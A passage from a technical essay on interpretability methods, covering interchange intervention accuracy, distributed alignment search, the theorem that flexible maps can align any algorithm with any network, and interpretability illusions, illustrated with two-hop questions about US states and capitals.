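This has to hold for every input x and every edit i that the map covers. Large networks rarely agree perfectly with a simple model, so researchers report the interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA. It is the share of edits after which the network gives the answer that the simple model predicts:

IIA = (1/N) × Σ [edited answer of L on (base, source) = edited answer of H on (base, source)]

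The sum runs over N pairs of questions, and the bracket is 1 if the answers match and 0 otherwise. If every question were used only as its own source, the copying would change nothing, and IIA would equal ordinary accuracy.

### Sixteen swaps

Take four questions, which ask for the capital and the flower of the state containing Dallas and of the state containing Miami. Each can be the base or the source, which gives 16 pairs. The simple model keeps the base question's relation and takes the source question's state, so it predicts these answers:

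| Base question | Source: either Dallas question | Source: either Miami question |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas, capital | Austin | Tallahassee |
| Dallas, flower | Bluebonnet | Orange blossom |
| Miami, capital | Austin | Tallahassee |
| Miami, flower | Bluebonnet | Orange blossom |

A network that gave the predicted answer on 14 of the 16 pairs would have an IIA of 88%. Four networks could all answer the unedited questions perfectly but differ in what the chosen place contains.

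| What the chosen place contains | Answer after the edit | Matches, all 16 pairs | Matches, 8 pairs with different cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state, which the network then uses | The base's relation applied to the source's state | 16 | 8 |
| Nothing that affects the answer | The base's own answer | 8 | 0 |
| The finished answer | The source's answer | 8 | 4 |
| The city, followed by a joint table | The base's relation looked up for the source's city | 16 | 8 |

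The second network shows that edits can reveal what behavioural tests miss. It has perfect accuracy, but its IIA is only 50%, all of it from pairs where the simple model predicts no change. It fails on every pair where the answer should change. An IIA therefore means little unless one knows how many of the pairs should change the answer.

Mixing relations reveals that the third network stores the finished answer rather than the state. If the researcher had swapped only between capital questions, the results could not have distinguished "Tallahassee" from the state of Florida. But when the researcher copies from Miami's flower question into Dallas's capital question, the network answers "orange blossom".

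The fourth network is harder to detect because it never works out the state, yet replacing Dallas with Miami gives the predicted answer on every pair. A pure joint table can therefore have an IIA of 100%. One way to detect it is to copy from a question about Houston into a question about Dallas itself, such as who its mayor is. Both cities are in Texas, so the answer should stay the same if the edit replaces only the state, but change to Houston's mayor if it replaces the city.

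### Learning where to cut

So far the chosen place has been a ready-made set of numbers, but networks often spread a variable across many numbers that also carry other information. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a tiny network that computes "A and B" from two inputs, each 0 or 1. It mixes the inputs into two internal numbers and answers "true" if their sum exceeds 1.8:

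h1 = 0.94 × A − 0.34 × B

h2 = 0.34 × A + 0.94 × B

The network is right on all four inputs. Suppose a researcher takes h1 to stand for A. She runs the base input (0, 1) and copies in h1 from the source input (1, 1). The simple model now has A = 1 and B = 1, so it predicts "true". The network's sum is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, and it outputs "false". This is the only mismatch among the 16 possible pairs of base and source inputs, but an exact abstraction allows no mismatches.

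The fault is in the map, because the two formulas rotate the point (A, B) by 20 degrees. Rotating it back gives two numbers, one equal to A and the other to B. If the researcher swaps the first number and then reapplies the rotation, every edit gives the predicted answer.

In a large network, nobody knows the right rotation in advance. Distributed alignment search, or DAS, learns it. The researcher chooses a layer, a position and a number of dimensions, k, and starts with an arbitrary rotation R. Each edit rotates the base and source states, exchanges k of their coordinates and rotates the result back:

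new state = R⁻¹(k coordinates of R × source state, the rest from R × base state)

She compares the network's answer with the simple model's prediction and adjusts R, but not the network's weights, to make the predicted answer more likely. After many pairs, R picks out the k directions that best reproduce the predictions when exchanged.

Geiger and colleagues tried DAS on a small network trained to judge whether two pairs of objects have the same relation, equal or unequal, which it did with perfect accuracy. The simple model first checks each pair for equality and then compares the two results. When the researchers searched over groups of individual numbers, the best IIA was 60%, not far above the 50% expected by chance. With DAS, it reached 100% in the first layer but stayed near 50% in the third, so the result doesn't hold for the whole network. The DAS scores were also measured on the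 same pairs used to learn the rotation.

They then checked whether a variable that had passed could be broken down further. They trained BERT, an early language model from Google, to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". Using DAS, they found a part of the state that behaved like the answer to "does the first word imply the second?", with an IIA of 100%. But a second rotation split most of this part into the identities of the first and second words, with an IIA of up to 98%. The researchers concluded that the part was a "data structure" holding the two words, not their relation. Their equality network passed the same check because its variable could not be broken down into the objects it compared.

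BERT's variable resembles the one in the network that passes the city along and looks up the state later. In both cases, the simple model predicted the edit's result correctly, even though the step it describes had not yet happened at the edited location. The equivalent check for a two-hop question is to look for a part of the supposed "Texas" representation that distinguishes Dallas from Houston.

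### Four algorithms for one task

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) applied the method to Alpaca in *Interpretability at Scale*. Alpaca is a general-purpose language model, a 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA trained to follow instructions. It is weak by current standards, but the study is a good example of testing rival algorithms. The researchers gave Alpaca an item's price and told it to say yes only if the price was between two given amounts, such as $1.30 and $8.55. Alpaca was right 85% of the time.

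The researchers wrote down four algorithms that would all solve the task perfectly, so correct answers alone could not distinguish them. They then looked for each algorithm's intermediate value using an extended version of DAS that also learns how many dimensions to swap.

| Intermediate value | Highest IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the price is above the lower limit | 90% | About 50% |
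| Whether it is above the lower limit, and whether it is below the upper | 86% | About 50% |
| The midpoint between the limits | 70% | About 60% |
| The two limits together, as one value | 72% | About 60% |

The IIA for the first two algorithms is as high as the model's own accuracy, which is about the most one can expect from an algorithm that never makes mistakes. The other two score only slightly higher than a random rotation. Each figure is the best across many layers and positions, which inflates all four, but that can't explain the gap between the first two and the other two.

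Wu and colleagues also tested the map on prompts it was not trained on. They learned a rotation for prices between $5.49 and $8.49 and used it unchanged for prices between $2.51 and $5.51. The IIA was 94% on the first range and 95% on the second. It was 83% both when they put irrelevant text before the instruction and when they asked for "True" and "False" instead of "yes" and "no". The last result is evidence that the swapped part represents a comparison of prices and not the word the model is about to output.

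The first algorithm is the second with one variable left out, so the two are compatible. For this reason, Wu and colleagues say that an IIA of 100% would identify a correct causal structure in the model, "though perhaps not the only correct abstraction".

### What a high IIA licenses

Suppose a researcher reports an IIA of 95% for the bridge in questions about U.S. states. She can claim that 95% of the time, for questions like those she tested, replacing this part of the hidden state at this layer and position with its counterpart from another such question gives the answer the simple model predicts. She could not have learned this from behaviour alone. It rules out every account on which that part of the hidden state has no effect on the answer.

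The figure is an average, so it can be high even if the network fails completely on one kind of question. If 95 of 100 pairs have a country as the bridge and five have a year, a network that never uses the year can still score 95%.

IIA also depends only on which word scores highest. In the earlier example, the network's shortcut gives Austin one point and the composed route gives it four. Every swap at natural strength changes the answer, so the IIA is 100%, even though a fifth of Austin's score doesn't pass through the bridge. For the same-route premise, a high IIA shows at most that the edited route outweighs the others after the edit.

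We also can't tell from IIA how the network carries out the second step. A network that uses additive association can match the simple model on all 16 pairs, and so can one that stores a separate list of capitals for each kind of question, provided the lists agree. The premise that the second step is shared therefore needs other tests, such as revising a stored fact.

The result also depends on how freely the researcher could choose the map. DAS allows only rotations, but a theorem shows that if the map can be arbitrarily complex, practically any algorithm can be aligned with any network. This matters even more to those who define implementing an algorithm as having that algorithm as a causal abstraction.

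### States that no question produces

An interchange intervention can copy only states that some input has produced. Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, prove that passing every such test is equivalent to satisfying constructive abstraction on those states alone, a weaker relation they call interchange abstraction. Geiger and colleagues' theory lets the map leave all other states untranslated, so the theory makes no prediction about them. In Lorenz and Tull's stricter version, the map covers every value the chosen numbers could take.

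Suppose a network has natural internal states for Texas and Florida. A researcher can also create a state halfway between them, or a Florida pattern five times as strong as usual. Strict constructive abstraction requires the map to assign a U.S. state to each of these created states and the network to answer accordingly, while interchange abstraction places no requirement on them. Anthropic's researchers probably created states of this kind when they doubled the strength of a swap or set features to a multiple of their usual values, so a high IIA would not have been enough to predict the results.

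This gap can matter even for predicting answers to ordinary questions, because a new question might put the network in an internal state that no tested question produced. If the researcher tested cities in ten U.S. states, a city in an eleventh can produce an internal state at the chosen place that none of her edits copied.

Lorenz and Tull also define a stronger relation, mechanism-level abstraction, in which each rule of the simple model must match a specific part of the network. For two-hop questions, every path from the city's name to the answer would have to pass through the places assigned to the bridge and the relation. Constructive abstraction allows a path that bypasses them, as long as it never changes the winning word. The stronger relation would exclude the shortcut worth one point, but it would rarely hold for a bridge at a single place in a transformer, because attention can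 carry information from the city's name to the last word along many other paths. Lorenz and Tull leave open how many of the abstractions researchers care about meet the condition.

### When does an edit count as changing the bridge?

Every version of the theory pairs edits to the network with interventions on the simple model. In *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025) ask what justifies this pairing. In their opening dialogue, Sofia is sure that A causes B. She tells Omar to set B to 5 and predicts that A will not change. Omar does something that sets B to 5, but A changes too. Sofia says he must have also intervened on A and asks him to try again. When he gets the result she predicted, she takes it as confirmation.

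Sofia's claim was never at risk, because she accepted an action as the right intervention only if it had the predicted effect. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that under this rule, every causal model that fits the undisturbed observations passes every test. They also show that the rule is hard to avoid, because it follows from four requirements that each look reasonable:

- An action that has the effects of a certain intervention counts as that intervention.
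- One action doesn't count as two interventions with different predicted effects.
- Whether an action counts doesn't depend on which other interventions are under consideration.
- An action that creates new dependencies between the variables doesn't count as an intervention.

To make a claim that could turn out false, a researcher has to give up at least one of them.

What an intervention changes is clearer in a neural network than in most systems. In economics or medicine, people can dispute what an action changed. Jørgensen and colleagues note that interventions on a network's activations seem unambiguous, because the network is literally a causal model and the researcher sets the activation values herself.

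We then know which numbers changed, but not whether changing them amounts to changing Texas to Florida. Only the alignment map connects the two, and a researcher can end up following Sofia's rule when she applies the map. If the edited model answers "Tallahassee", she counts the edit as a clean change of the bridge. If it answers "Miami" or still answers "Austin", she decides that the edit missed part of Texas or disturbed something else. Either explanation may be true, and some of the failed swaps in Claude probably do have such causes. But if she explains every failure this way, no result can count against the claim that the model uses the bridge.

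She can avoid this by fixing the map before she sees the results that test it. For example, she could learn the directions for Texas and Florida from questions about capitals, then use them unchanged in questions about flowers and count every failure. Wu and colleagues did much the same when they applied their rotation to a new range of prices. The map could fail on the new cases, so its success there is evidence that the edit changes the variable the researcher says it does.

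## Edits that succeed because they were searched for

Distributed alignment search (DAS) makes the selectivity premise hard to check because it adjusts which part of the model's internal state is edited until the edits give the predicted answers. It may find the model's representation of Florida, or some other change that also makes the model answer "Tallahassee". Either way, the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) will be high. How easily a search can succeed without finding the bridge depends partly on how complex its alignment map is allowed to be.

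### Why any algorithm fits any network

DAS allows only rotations of the state. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, considered maps that can be any reversible function. They proved that a researcher can then align any algorithm with any network, provided that five assumptions hold:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts made from a fixed set of tokens are.
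- No layer loses information, so different inputs always give different states.
- At every layer, each possible answer has some state from which the network would give it.
- The network has enough layers for the algorithm's steps and enough numbers in each layer for its variables, with at least one to spare.
- The network answers every input correctly.

The assumptions are fairly mild for language models. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights almost surely meets the second if its numbers have unlimited precision. The third can fail in theory, because a model's last layer may be unable to give some tokens the highest score, but this seems rare in practice.

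The proof builds the map one layer at a time.

1. The researcher rewrites each state that an input can produce as a new list of numbers, chosen so that every number on its own identifies the whole state. She can do this because the states are countable and the real numbers are not.
2. She assigns one of these numbers to each variable of the algorithm. Because the number identifies the whole state, she can read from it whatever value the algorithm gives that variable. The spare numbers preserve the values of earlier variables.
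3. Copying one number from another run usually creates a combination that no input produces. Nothing so far determines which network state this combination stands for, so she can choose one from which the network gives the answer that the algorithm predicts. Each answer has uncountably many such states, so every combination can have its own and the map stays reversible.

After the third step, every edit gives the predicted answer by construction.

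### A joint table that passes for composition

Suppose a network answers four questions from a joint table. At the chosen layer, its state is two numbers, the table entry and a spare 0 that later layers ignore. A researcher rewrites the state so that both numbers identify the question.

| Question | Network's state | Rewritten state | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas, capital | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | Austin |
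| Dallas, flower | (2, 0) | (2, 2) | Bluebonnet |
| Miami, capital | (3, 0) | (3, 3) | Tallahassee |
| Miami, flower | (4, 0) | (4, 4) | Orange blossom |

She declares that the first rewritten number stands for the U.S. state, where 1 and 2 mean Texas and 3 and 4 mean Florida. Then she copies that number from Miami's flower question into Dallas's capital question, which gives (4, 1). If the network reasons compositionally, it should now answer "Tallahassee". No question produces (4, 1), so she is free to assign it to the network state (3, 0.1), from which the network answers "Tallahassee". If she assigns the other eleven mixed pairs in the same way, the IIA is 100%, even when the two questions have different relations.

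The network never computed the state or applied "capital of" to it. The researcher had to know that Tallahassee is the capital of Florida to decide what (4, 1) stands for, so the second hop happens in her map. Adding questions, such as one about the mayor of Dallas, would not reveal the joint table if she could also extend the map to cover them.

### Near-perfect scores in untrained networks

The theorem proves that such maps exist, but not that a search can find them. To test whether one can, Sutter and colleagues trained small reversible neural networks to act as alignment maps. They began with the original DAS task of comparing two pairs of objects. With linear maps, IIA again dropped in the third layer. With the more flexible maps, IIA was close to its maximum in every layer, so the apparent location of the variable depended on the kind of map. Even in a network with random weights, IIA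 exceeded 80%.

The next experiment used Pythia, a family of small language models, and sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm works out the order in which the names appear, then uses that order to choose the name. Only the two larger models, with 160 and 410 million parameters, learned the task. But the flexible maps aligned the algorithm with models of every size, and the alignment was perfect in untrained models. The 410-million-parameter model began to manage the task around training step 3,000, while an eight-layer map gave near-perfect IIA from the start of training onward.

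An untrained network does not solve the task, so the theorem does not cover these results. A likely explanation is that random layers preserve the names and their order, and that an eight-layer map is powerful enough to do the rest of the task itself.

The search did not always succeed. For an algorithm that copies the first object and then computes the answer, IIA stayed near 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their maps were too small, because the network's states seemed to encode the object's identity.

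### Restricting the map and holding out cases

One reply is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. With a rotation, the researcher can't choose what a mixed state stands for, because reversing the rotation determines the new state and the network's own layers determine the answer.

In the joint table above, swapping one rotated coordinate moves an entry by a fixed share of the difference between the two runs. To match composition, entry 1 would have to stay nearest to 1 when the source is entry 2, which requires a share below one half, and move nearest to 3 when the source is entry 3, which requires a share of at least three quarters. No rotation can meet both conditions, so none makes this table match composition. But linearity doesn't exclude every joint table. The network that passes the city along and looks up the answer later still matches composition on all sixteen pairs.

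In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, IIA with a linear map rose during training roughly as the model learned the task. This makes linear maps look more trustworthy, but Sutter and colleagues say they can't formalize this intuition. A researcher who uses only linear maps may also miss variables that a network stores non-linearly. Small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences store symbols this way, although Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, knew of no such variable in a pretrained large language model.

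Another reply is to test the map on cases that weren't used in the search. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the map will work there, because constructing it requires complete information about the network and every input. But the high scores in the experiments came from held-out test sets, and Sutter and colleagues point out that their learned maps generalised to this unseen data. The maps failed only on a harder test, where the training and test sentences contained different names and IIA on the test sentences was low.

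For two-hop questions, this suggests holding out whole bridge entities. A researcher could learn a rotation from cities in 40 U.S. states and test it on swaps among the other ten. If she held out only some of the questions about Florida, a flexible map could still learn from the rest that Florida goes with Tallahassee.

### What it takes to implement an algorithm

Hilary Putnam raised a version of this problem in 1988. He argued that if any mapping from physical states to computational states is allowed, practically any object implements any simple computation. David Chalmers replied in the 1990s that the object must also have separate parts whose causal relations match those of the computation. The alignment maps in the new theorem meet a requirement of this kind, because they give each variable its own numbers and edits to those numbers have the predicted effects. The theorem therefore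 shows that requiring causal structure does not remove the problem if the parts can be defined freely.

Geiger and colleagues accept much of this. They define implementation as abstraction under translation. A translation redescribes the network's state in new variables without losing information, as a rotation does. A network implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network after some translation from a permitted class, C:

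network → translation in C → grouping of variables → algorithm

If C contains every possible translation, every network that meets the theorem's conditions implements every algorithm for its task. Many of these claims of implementation fail when C is limited to linear functions.

One example is a circuit that judges whether two pairs of objects have the same relation. It checks whether the first pair matches, then gets the final answer directly from all four objects, without a component for the second pair. We can still infer the missing comparison, because if the first pair matches and the final answer is "same", the second pair must match too. The translated description therefore includes a comparison of the second pair. But to change only the first comparison in that description, a researcher has to rewrite another component's rule in the original circuit, not just set one value.

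Geiger and colleagues acknowledge a strong intuition that such a circuit doesn't really implement the step-by-step algorithm. They still favour the broad definition, because any translation gives a researcher reliable control over the system, at least in principle. They think the intuition is about good explanation, which requires more than implementation. In favour of linear maps, they note that later parts of a network can easily read information stored in linear form. But they don't settle on a single C, and they expect the right restriction to vary with the system and the task.

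Their main test of an explanation is whether it predicts new behaviour. For example, we might say that a child can tell whether two shapes or two faces are the same because the child uses a general comparison step. This explanation predicts that the child can also tell whether two arrows point the same way, up or down. If the child can't, the step is less general than we thought.

The network with the joint table implements composition under the broad definition. The argument from edits needs a stronger definition, because composition is supposed to predict answers about new cities, and the four-question map predicts none. A map that put a new Texan city among the other Texan ones, without further adjustment, would be evidence of composition in this stronger sense.

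### How many explanations fit one small network

Ambiguity can also arise without a flexible map. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to check the possible explanations one by one. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. There are several ways to compute XOR, such as checking that at least one input is true but not both, or checking separately for "only the first" and "only the second".

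The researchers first looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that compute XOR on their own, and found 85 that did so perfectly. For each circuit, there were on average about 536 consistent ways to assign logical operations to its neurons.

They then worked in the other direction, as DAS does, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for groups of neurons that, when swapped, behaved like the algorithms' variables. They found 159 minimal mappings with an IIA of 100%, including some for each algorithm. Swapping ordinary neurons was enough to produce this ambiguity, so restricting the map to rotations would not have removed it.

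Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of perfect minimal mappings from 8 to 3,700 and the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect minimal mapping. Training one network on several logical operations at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four operations.

The first trend suggests that the size of language models makes the problem worse, but the second offers some hope because these models learn many tasks. Méloux and colleagues could not enumerate every explanation for a large network, but they found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of one trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones.

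They also ask whether an explanation has to be unique. An engineer who wants to predict or control a network may be satisfied with any explanation that works. But to conclude from edits that a model uses composition, we have to rule out other methods. If composition and another algorithm both reach an IIA of 100%, the score is no evidence for composition over the other. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that, even for a single algorithm, exact agreement under matching edits can hold without assigning each variable to a particular part of the network.

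Two-hop questions allow behavioural tests that XOR does not. XOR has only four possible inputs, and every algorithm that computes it gives the same outputs for them. Composition and joint lookup lead to different answers for a new city or a revised fact.

### When a part moves the answer more than the whole

Even a single linear direction can give a misleading result. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) starts from a puzzle in published results on CausalGym, a benchmark for methods of locating concepts in language models. Edits found by DAS typically have two to three times the effect of copying the entire state. Copying the entire state also copies the part that DAS edits, so some of the effect must come from changing that part without the rest.

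Let Δ be the difference between the states in the source and base runs, and let w record how much the new answer's lead over the old one rises per unit of each number in the state. For small changes, the effects are:

copying the whole state: w · Δ

copying only the part along a direction d (of length 1): (w · d) × (d · Δ)

If we split the state into perpendicular directions, the effects of copying the parts add up to the effect of copying the whole. Copying one part can therefore have a larger effect than copying the whole only if the other parts have a combined effect in the opposite direction.

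Suppose the state has two numbers, and raising either by 1 raises Tallahassee's lead over Austin by 1. The first number is 1 higher in the Miami run than in the Dallas run, and the second is the same in both. The direction with the largest effect lies halfway between Δ and w. The figures below are rounded.

| What the researcher copies | Change in first number | Change in second number | Change in Tallahassee's lead |
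|---|---|---|---|
| The whole state | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The part along the best direction | 0.854 | 0.354 | 1.207 |
| The rest | 0.146 | −0.354 | −0.207 |

The best direction has a larger effect because it also changes the second number, which is the same for Dallas and Miami. So the larger effect doesn't show that this direction isolates the difference between the two states more cleanly. A direction along the first number alone would isolate that difference perfectly, and its effect is exactly 1.

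How far a part can exceed the whole depends on the angle θ between Δ and w. When all the pairs of inputs share one w direction, Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that, for small changes:

largest effect of one direction ÷ effect of the whole state = ½ × (1 + 1/cos θ)

At 45 degrees, the formula gives the 1.207 in the table. In their experiments on tasks with two possible answers, the median angle just before the output was 79.7 degrees, which gives about 3.3.

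### How the training objective sets the size of the effect

In one of their examples, Alibaba's small model Qwen2.5-0.5B has to sum up a film review as "great" or "terrible". The total effect is the change in the model's preference between the two words when the whole review is replaced with its opposite. Copying the entire final state from the opposite review has exactly this effect, because the output depends only on that state. Copying a single direction learned by DAS had 2.98 times the total effect.

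DAS usually trains with cross-entropy, which keeps rewarding a higher probability for the predicted answer even after the edit's effect exceeds that of copying the whole state (the total effect). Tanyel and Ayvaz almost eliminated this excess by using an objective that penalises any departure from the total effect, above or below. Across fourteen models, the median effect of DAS with cross-entropy ranged from 1.64 to 3.00 times the total effect. With the new objective and the same starting points, the learned direction's effect was a median of 3% away from the total effect.

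Inside the network, they compared each learned direction with whole-state patching at the same layer and position, a useful reference because it involves no training and transfers only what the network computed in the source run. In six small models, DAS had a significantly larger effect at 16,489 of the 18,221 places they tested. For the word "cherished" at layer 10 of the review, whole-state patching produced 0.09 of the total effect and the learned direction produced 0.86. At 4,300 places, the learned direction changed the output although whole-state patching had no significant effect of the expected kind, even when combined with patching another part of the sentence. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 0.04 of the total.

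Testing on held-out cases does not solve this problem, because it detects a map that has memorised particular names but not a direction that pushes every answer too far. On held-out prompts from RAVEL, a benchmark of facts about entities such as cities, DAS exceeded the total effect in 223 of the 224 cases where some direction could do so. IIA can also miss the excess, because the learned direction and the whole state both score 100% if they succeed on every pair.

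In a two-hop experiment, the researcher could ask for the capital of the state containing Miami, copy the model's whole hidden state into the same question about Dallas, and measure how much Tallahassee gains on Austin. If the copy produces a gain of 2 points and her learned "Texas to Florida" direction produces 5, she should not attribute the extra 3 to the model's own use of the intermediate step, the US state. Both questions need to ask for the capital, because a hidden state copied from a question about Florida's state flower could also carry "orange blossom".

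Showing that an edit to one direction has no larger effect than an edit to the whole state doesn't establish that the edit is selective either. The whole state may already contain the answer, "Tallahassee", and editing a direction that carries part of that answer could have a much smaller effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz say their comparison measures the size of an effect, not whether the direction is specific to the variable.

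### Directions that nobody fitted to the answer

The best-known swaps inside Claude did not come from a search of this kind. Gurnee and colleagues used Jacobian-lens directions, Lindsey and colleagues used features, and neither group adjusted its directions to make the edit produce the expected answer. Neither the theorem about unrestricted maps nor the near-perfect scores in untrained networks explains why these swaps succeed, because the researchers had no flexible map to adjust.

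The finding about inflated effects applies only partly to untrained directions. Tanyel and Ayvaz found no excess on average when they used directions that they had not trained. Outside the task with names, the difference between the average states of two classes had 0.88 times the effect of the whole state, summed over all the places tested. The average gradient, the direction that raises the new answer's lead fastest, had 0.93 times the effect. A direction halfway between these two had 2.11 times the effect, also without training. An excess therefore depends on the direction, and training matters because it tends to select directions that produce one.

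These figures describe edits that copy a value from another run. A lens swap instead exchanges the amounts of two concepts within one run, so it can write more "ant" into the state than a question about ants would. Doubling the strength of the swap moves the state even further. The lens also favours effective directions. A researcher who chooses the layers or the strength by looking at which edits succeed is again partly searching for edits that work. Patching in the whole state from a question about ants, at the same layers, would show whether the spider swap moves the answer further than the model's own states do.

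The non-uniqueness that Méloux and colleagues found applies in full, because it doesn't depend on fitting. They tested every candidate on the same finished network, and many passed. A lens swap that turns 8 into 6 is evidence for an algorithm with the animal as its middle step, but an additive algorithm with the same middle value also predicts 6.

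## Edits that act through a route the model was not using

An edit that changes only "Texas" to "Florida" can still mislead. The model may normally get "Austin" without using "Texas", and the edit may activate a dormant route from Florida to Tallahassee. The same-route premise, that the edit acts through the route the model normally uses, is then false even though the edit looks perfect.

### Two parts that do nothing alone

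Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this can happen in a network with three hidden neurons. The network copies its input, x, to its output:

h1 = x, h2 = 0, h3 = x

output = 0 × h1 + 2 × h2 + 1 × h3

The neuron h1 varies with the input but does not affect the output. The neuron h2 could affect the output, but it is always 0. Only h3 passes information from the input to the output. Suppose a researcher runs the network on the input 1 and replaces parts of its state with the corresponding parts from a run on the input 5.

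| What she copies | State after the edit | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h1 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h2 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h3 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The part along the direction halfway between h1 and h2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| The whole state | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |

The two runs differ by 4 in h1. Copying along the halfway direction raises both h1 and h2 by 2. The increase in h2 adds 4 to the output, while h3 still holds the old value. h2 contributes nothing in any unedited run, but a researcher who saw only the output might wrongly conclude that the halfway direction carries the input. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion.

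They found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small when it completed sentences about two people. If Mary and John go to a store and John then gives some milk to someone, the model correctly supplies "Mary". Earlier work had found one of the model's MLPs unimportant for this task. They used DAS to learn a direction in that MLP's state for the order of the two names. Editing that direction removed 46.7% of the lead of "Mary" over "John", while copying the MLP's whole state increased the lead by 8%.

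The test for the illusion splits the learned direction into a part that affects the MLP's output and a part that does not. The second part exists because the MLP's output matrix turns 3,072 numbers into 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the MLP's state have no effect on its output. If the edit still works using only the first part, this is evidence against the illusion. The test also compares how much each part varies between inputs. In the MLP, the second part varied more, as in the small network.

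They then ran similar tests on a direction in the residual stream, using the part that three important attention heads read.

| What they copied | Lead removed, MLP | Lead removed, residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part that later components read | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole state | −8% | 123.6% |

The residual-stream direction kept most of its effect, so Makelov and colleagues accept it as a faithful description of what the model uses. They recommend checking more than the final output and searching in the residual stream, because everything the model computes at a position passes through it. They also found an effective direction in the MLP after replacing its weights with random numbers, so finding one is poor evidence of what the MLP has learned.

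*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) follows this advice and also changes the search to look for parts of the state that are as independent of one another as possible, instead of parts with a large effect on the answer. The search is then no longer pushed to join a part that varies to an unrelated part that can change the output.

Edits to the residual stream can still act through a route the model was not using. Tanyel and Ayvaz edited it at single positions, so the model could still use the other positions, and their DAS directions often changed the output where whole-state patching had no significant effect. Holding all later attention patterns at their unedited values removed 75% of the summed effect at these places, so many of the edits worked by changing those patterns. For the word "cherished" in their film review, the same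 test removed 89% of the learned direction's effect, leaving about as much as whole-state patching produces.

### Is it an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the test also rejects h3, the neuron that carries the signal. The output depends on the hidden layer through the direction (0, 2, 1), and h3's component along that direction is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Copying only this component gives 1.8 instead of 5.

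The result depends on how one scales the direction. Wu and colleagues note that the original code rescales it to length 1, and they expect this to make the drop larger, but the output instead returns to 5. The illusory direction also gives 5 after rescaling, because a single output depends on the network's state along only one direction. Without rescaling, the illusory direction gives 2.6 and looks better than h3. Neither version of the test can therefore identify the illusion in this network. The test is more informative for a real MLP, whose output depends on its state along hundreds of directions.

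Wu and colleagues also doubt the evidence from GPT-2. The MLP edit made the model prefer the other name in only 4.2% of cases, although the model gets 91.6% of unedited sentences right. They regard this as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues argue that a model often uses several components for a task, so a component matters if editing it removes nearly half of the correct name's lead, even if that edit alone rarely changes the answer.

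In another experiment, Makelov and colleagues trained directions to change facts, for example to make GPT-2 XL place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Wu and colleagues reply that each direction was fitted to a single pair of facts and only had to produce the other fact's answer. This is a strong objection to that experiment, but it does not apply to the one with Mary and John, where the test sentences used new names and templates.

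The deeper disagreement is about how to divide a network into parts. If we replace h1 and h2 with their sum and difference, the small network computes

output = x − x + x

The illusory direction contributes the first x, and the difference between h1 and h2 cancels it. In this description, the direction is active in every run, and the edit changes one of the two contributions that normally cancel. Wu and colleagues say that real cases of this kind would be "interesting evidence of latent causal structure rather than a worrisome illusion". Makelov and colleagues accept that the redescription is possible, but their results suggest that illusory directions exist in any MLP between two components that communicate. They find it implausible that all these MLPs contain strong contributions that happen to cancel.

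The same-route premise fails under either description, because h1 and h2 together add nothing to the output in an unedited run and the edit makes them add 4. If the Florida edit worked this way, it would show that the model can produce "Tallahassee" but would not show how it normally produces "Austin".

A researcher also can't rely on the size of the effect to detect the problem. Tanyel and Ayvaz point out that the illusory edit in the small network has exactly the same effect as copying the whole state. The residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues accept has a larger effect than copying the whole state does.

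### States that the model never produces

No input puts the three-neuron network in the state (3, 2, 1). Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) argue in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that common edits often create such states. Suppose a network's natural states fill a disc of radius 1. An edit that takes the first number from the state (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, 1.41 from the centre. With enough edits of this kind, some states will fall outside almost any shape other than a box aligned with the axes.

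The researchers also tested three common kinds of edit on real models, including a form of DAS on the price-comparison task that Alpaca solved. All three moved the states measurably away from natural ones. The researchers raise the same concern about Lindsey and colleagues' work on Claude, in which some edits multiplied features by up to 15.

A divergence is harmless if it has no effect on later layers, as with any change to h1 in the small network. It is harmful if it activates a hidden pathway, meaning a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs. Whether it matters also depends on the claim, because a change that does not alter the answer may still mislead a researcher studying what a particular layer does.

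Grant and colleagues illustrate the harmful kind with a network that assigns an input to class A if the summed activity of three units is above 0. Each class has two natural states, A1 and A2 in class A and B1 and B2 in class B. The edit adds the difference between the two class averages to a class B state.

| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
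| A2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B1 or B2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
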